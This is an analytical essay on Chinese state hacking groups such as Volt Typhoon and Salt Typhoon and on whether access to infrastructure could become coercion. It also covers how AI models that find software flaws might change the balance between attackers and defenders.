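Hackers may break into another country's networks to steal information, which is espionage, or to gain peacetime access to power, water, transport or telecom systems that they could disrupt in a crisis, which is called prepositioning. One break-in can serve both purposes, so investigators have to infer the hackers' intention from which systems they choose and what they do there. A break-in at a small town's water plant, for example, suggests prepositioning, because the plant has few secrets worth stealing.

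### Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon

In May 2023 Microsoft and Western intelligence agencies exposed a Chinese state hacking group that Microsoft calls Volt Typhoon. *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026) reports that Microsoft then had only medium confidence that the group was preparing to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis.

Nine months later, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency and the FBI concluded with high confidence that the group was preparing to cause disruption. CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024) reports that the hackers had broken into communications, energy, transport and water organisations on the American mainland and in Guam, and had kept their access for at least five years in some cases.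 Once inside, they did little except study the network and renew their stolen passwords, which is unusual for espionage. At one organisation they had reached a control system and could have moved on to a second. Canada's cyber agency considered the direct threat to Canada lower, but warned that disruption in the United States would probably spread across the border.

Salt Typhoon, a separate Chinese group, mainly spies. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) says it broke into at least nine American phone and internet companies, including Verizon and AT&T, and targeted the phones of politicians such as Donald Trump. *Salt Typhoon Cyber Spies Breached 80+ Nations, FBI Warns* (TechRepublic, 2025) says it reached more than 80 countries and 200 American organisations. Its access to phone networks might also let it disrupt them, but investigators have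 mostly described stolen data.

Removing the hackers has been difficult. T-Mobile detected Salt Typhoon early, and in 2024 four of its staff cut a compromised system's cable to get the group out, according to SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026). Other companies fared worse. According to CSIS's *Why China Is Now a Peer Competitor to the United States*, the U.S. government still cannot confidently say, two years on, that Salt Typhoon has gone.

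Volt Typhoon also survived an FBI operation in early 2024 that disrupted a network of hijacked devices it used to hide its activity. Researchers at the telecom company Lumen have since found the group using other devices, which it constantly replaces, and have notified hundreds of victims, according to Kapko (2026), in *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network*. Sources quoted in DiMolfetta (2026), in *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown*, say the victims also include US Energy Department facilities and utilities.

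The United States has acted against other Chinese groups. In August the Justice Department (2026) announced that it had seized platforms belonging to a contractor whose victims included NASA, the Federal Reserve and the Senate. In October the Justice Department (2026) seized tools from a different Chinese company, its second action against that company in two years. In *The Cyber Gap*, Ferren, Segal and Doshi conclude that American operations have disrupted individual campaigns but have done little to reduce China's overall capacity.

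Beijing denies involvement. In 2024 a Chinese government agency claimed that Volt Typhoon was a criminal ransomware group and that the United States had invented the link to China. But The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese officials at a private meeting in Geneva had linked the hacking to American support for Taiwan. The Americans present took this as an indirect admission and a warning.

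Some of the newer accusations rest on weaker evidence. A congressional investigation found that three Chinese state-owned telecom companies still had equipment or network connections in the United States, and that one company's network appeared on routes to Salt Typhoon's servers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds*). Internet traffic passes through many companies' networks, so its appearance there does not show that the company helped the hackers. Chinese experts quoted in *US Congress 'Salt Typhoon' report politicizes cybersecurity, lacks technical evidence* (Chen, 2026) make a similar objection.

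### How access could become coercion

For China to make another government obey by threatening its infrastructure, four things would have to be true:

1. China's access survives until the crisis.
2. China can use it to cause disruption on a large scale.
3. The other government believes that China can and will do this.
4. The other government gives in instead of enduring the disruption or retaliating.

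The evidence is strongest for lasting access. The Record's *Researchers warn Volt Typhoon still embedded in US utilities* quotes Rob Lee, head of the industrial security company Dragos, as saying that Volt Typhoon has compromised sites in the United States and other NATO countries that "we will never find". Some large electricity companies can find and remove the group, but Lee expects that many water utilities never will.

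China would still not know exactly which systems it could rely on. Suppose it has access to 200 American systems and defenders cut off its access to a quarter of the remaining ones each year. After three years it would have access to about 84. It would probably notice losing the others, but defenders might have discovered its access to some of the 84 and be watching, waiting to cut it off.

Utilities can also prepare to run without their normal networks. In May CISA started a programme that helps them isolate vital systems and keep working during an attack, according to The Washington Times (2026). But CISA has lost money and staff under the Trump administration, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Trump Administration’s Cyber Strategy Fundamentally Misunderstands China’s Threat* points out.

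### How much damage hackers have done

Russia's attacks on Ukraine's electricity grid are the best test of whether hackers can cause disruption on a large scale.

| Attack | Effect | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | About 225,000 customers lost power | One to six hours |
| December 2016 | Kyiv lost about a fifth of its electricity | About an hour |
| April 2022 | Defenders stopped an attack that could have affected about two million people | None |
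| October 2022 | A blackout during a wave of missile strikes | Not made public |

The 2015 cyberattack on Ukraine's power grid took at least six months to prepare, and engineers restored the power by driving to substations and operating the switches by hand. Missiles and drones have done far more harm. In the spring of 2024 alone, they knocked out about 9 gigawatts of Ukraine's generating capacity, roughly half of what the country needs at its winter peak.

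Hackers have had more success against phone networks. In December 2023, an attack on Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, cut off about 24 million customers, some for days. Ukrainian investigators found that Russian hackers had been in the company's network since at least May. The outage did not stop Ukraine from fighting.

Americans faced smaller attacks on their infrastructure this summer, during the war with Iran. *Changing China’s Cyber Calculus* (Ferren, 2026) reports that Iran-backed hackers attacked water utilities in at least 12 states, and that some operators lost control of their equipment and water pressure fell. Some utilities told customers to boil their water or switched to manual operation (Lyngaas, 2026, *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge*). But in early August, there was no widespread disruption to water supplies (ABC News,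 2026, *At least 12 states face cyberattacks on their water systems, sources say*). Iranian hackers also reportedly shut a small British power plant for four days, without threatening the wider grid (Ynet, 2026, *Iranian hackers shut UK power plant for four days*).

China could probably do considerably more than Iran because it has more skilled hackers and has spent years studying its targets. In 2023 the US Department of Defense thought China could cause "localized, temporary disruptions" (quoted in The Cipher Brief, 2023). That estimate is three years old, but there is still good reason to doubt that China could shut down the whole country. The United States has about 3,000 electricity companies and 50,000 community water systems, which use many different kinds of equipment.

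Failures can spread by themselves, though. In August 2003, overgrown trees and a software fault led to a blackout that affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Most had power again within two days.

### Why a revealed threat is often a spent one

A country can display a nuclear missile without making it less dangerous. But if China proved that it could turn off the power in Chicago, engineers would know where to look and could remove its access. China would face the same dilemma if it could secretly track American submarines. Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan's *The Logic of Coercion in Cyberspace* (2017) discusses how this dilemma affects hackers.

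A vague threat avoids some of this. Because of Volt Typhoon, American leaders already believe that China has access to some of their infrastructure, and they know they may not find all the compromised systems. Beijing could remind them of this in a crisis without naming a target. That might make a president more cautious, but it would be less useful for getting a specific concession, because nobody could tell how much damage refusing would bring.

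A government that believes the threat may still refuse to comply. But Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, warned in 2024 that China wanted to be able to "induce panic and break America's will to resist" (Thorbecke, 2025, *Trump's bigger China cyber threat isn't TikTok*). The Washington Times (2025) reports that the Pentagon's Defense Science Board expects long disruptions to weaken public support for a war.

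Research on past cyber operations gives little support to this fear. In *Cyber Strategy* (2018), Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and Ryan Maness examined 192 operations between rival states from 2000 to 2014. Few led to a concession, and those that did usually came with other kinds of pressure. *Invisible Digital Front* (2019), a study by Nadiya Kostyuk and Yuri Zhukov of the early years of the war in eastern Ukraine, found that cyberattacks had no clear effect on the fighting. Most of these operations were small, so they are weaker evidence about the effects of a blackout lasting weeks. But Ukraine's government has not surrendered despite long blackouts across the country caused by Russian missiles.

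Smaller states have also refused to give in. In 2022 a criminal gang disabled Costa Rica's tax and customs systems for weeks and demanded $20 million. The government declared a national emergency and did not pay. The same year, Iranian hackers took Albanian government services offline because Albania was hosting an Iranian opposition group. Albania expelled Iran's diplomats and kept hosting the group, although Albanian police raided its camp the following year.

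The United States could also retaliate against Chinese infrastructure, and if a cyberattack killed many people, it might respond with missiles. China would therefore have to persuade Washington that it would accept this risk, which is easier to believe in a war over Taiwan than in a trade dispute.

### First access to a more capable model

A lead in AI would mainly help Chinese hackers find ways into more systems. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had reached the level of its Claude Mythos Preview model first, Beijing would have had "first access" to a system that finds software flaws and combines them into attacks on its own. China could then have used it to get further into American infrastructure. This is a reasonable concern, although Chinese hackers had already broken into hundreds of organisations without such a model.

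AI might also make the attacks larger. Lennart Maschmeyer's *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) uses Russia's operations in Ukraine to argue that hackers have to trade off speed, intensity and control. A powerful attack usually takes a long time to prepare, and a rushed one may fail or spread too far. In 2017, for example, Russian malware aimed at Ukraine spread around the world and caused perhaps $10 billion of damage, some of it in Russia. AI that could study thousands of different utilities at once would ease this tradeoff.

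The same models help defenders. With access to Mythos Preview, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed almost 20 times as many security bugs in April 2026 as in an average month of 2025, according to Anthropic. Anthropic has an interest in publicising this, and the count may include bugs that an attacker could not have exploited. But the result suggests that AI can do much of the repair work.

Software fixes protect systems only after people install them. Suppose China finds a flaw seven months before American companies have a model that can find it. The table shows how long the flaw would stay unpatched for illustrative installation times.

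| System | Time to install the repair | Total exposure | Share due to China's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web browser | 2 weeks | 7.5 months | 93% |
| Water plant controller | 2 years | 31 months | 23% |

A lead of months would therefore matter most for modern software that updates itself. Old industrial equipment stays vulnerable for years no matter which country leads, because utilities are reluctant to shut down a working plant to install updates. The example also exaggerates China's advantage, since the slightly older American models would find many of the same flaws.

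During those months, China would probably gain more from attacking than the United States would gain from repairs. China could also fix its own systems first. Since 2021, Chinese rules have required technology companies to report security flaws in their products to the government within 48 hours, so Beijing would learn early about many of the flaws Chinese AI found.

Hacking is one of the few ways to turn a seven-month lead in AI into a more lasting advantage, because the access could outlast the lead. Repairing a flaw does not remove a hacker who has already used it to steal passwords, and Volt Typhoon has stayed in some networks for years. Once American companies caught up, they could use AI to search for the intruders, but small utilities would need outside help.

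For now the United States has this advantage, as the July tests of Kimi K3's hacking skills showed. In April, Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview to let them find and fix flaws. A Chinese laboratory might do the same for Chinese companies, but American utilities could not count on getting access.

### Delaying a war and ruling distant states

Chinese cyberattacks could slow American forces on their way to Taiwan even if nobody gave in to China's demands. A cargo ship takes about 12 days to sail from California to Guam, so a cyberattack that closed the port for four days would add a third to the delivery time. Attacks on railways, fuel supplies or phone networks near military bases could add to the delay. The Defense Science Board calls the likely delays "potentially severe".

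A delay of several days could matter a lot in a war whose outcome depends on the first few weeks. The cyberattack would only have to work once, and China would lose little by revealing its access at that point. The main danger for China is that an attack on American civilians could bring the United States into a war it might otherwise have stayed out of.

To rule Brazil or Nigeria through cyberattacks, China would need a threat that worked in one dispute after another for years. Each attack would show the victim which systems to replace, and other countries would check their own. China might punish a distant government this way, or sometimes get a small concession, but to keep control it would have to keep breaking in faster than its victims could repair their networks and find new suppliers.
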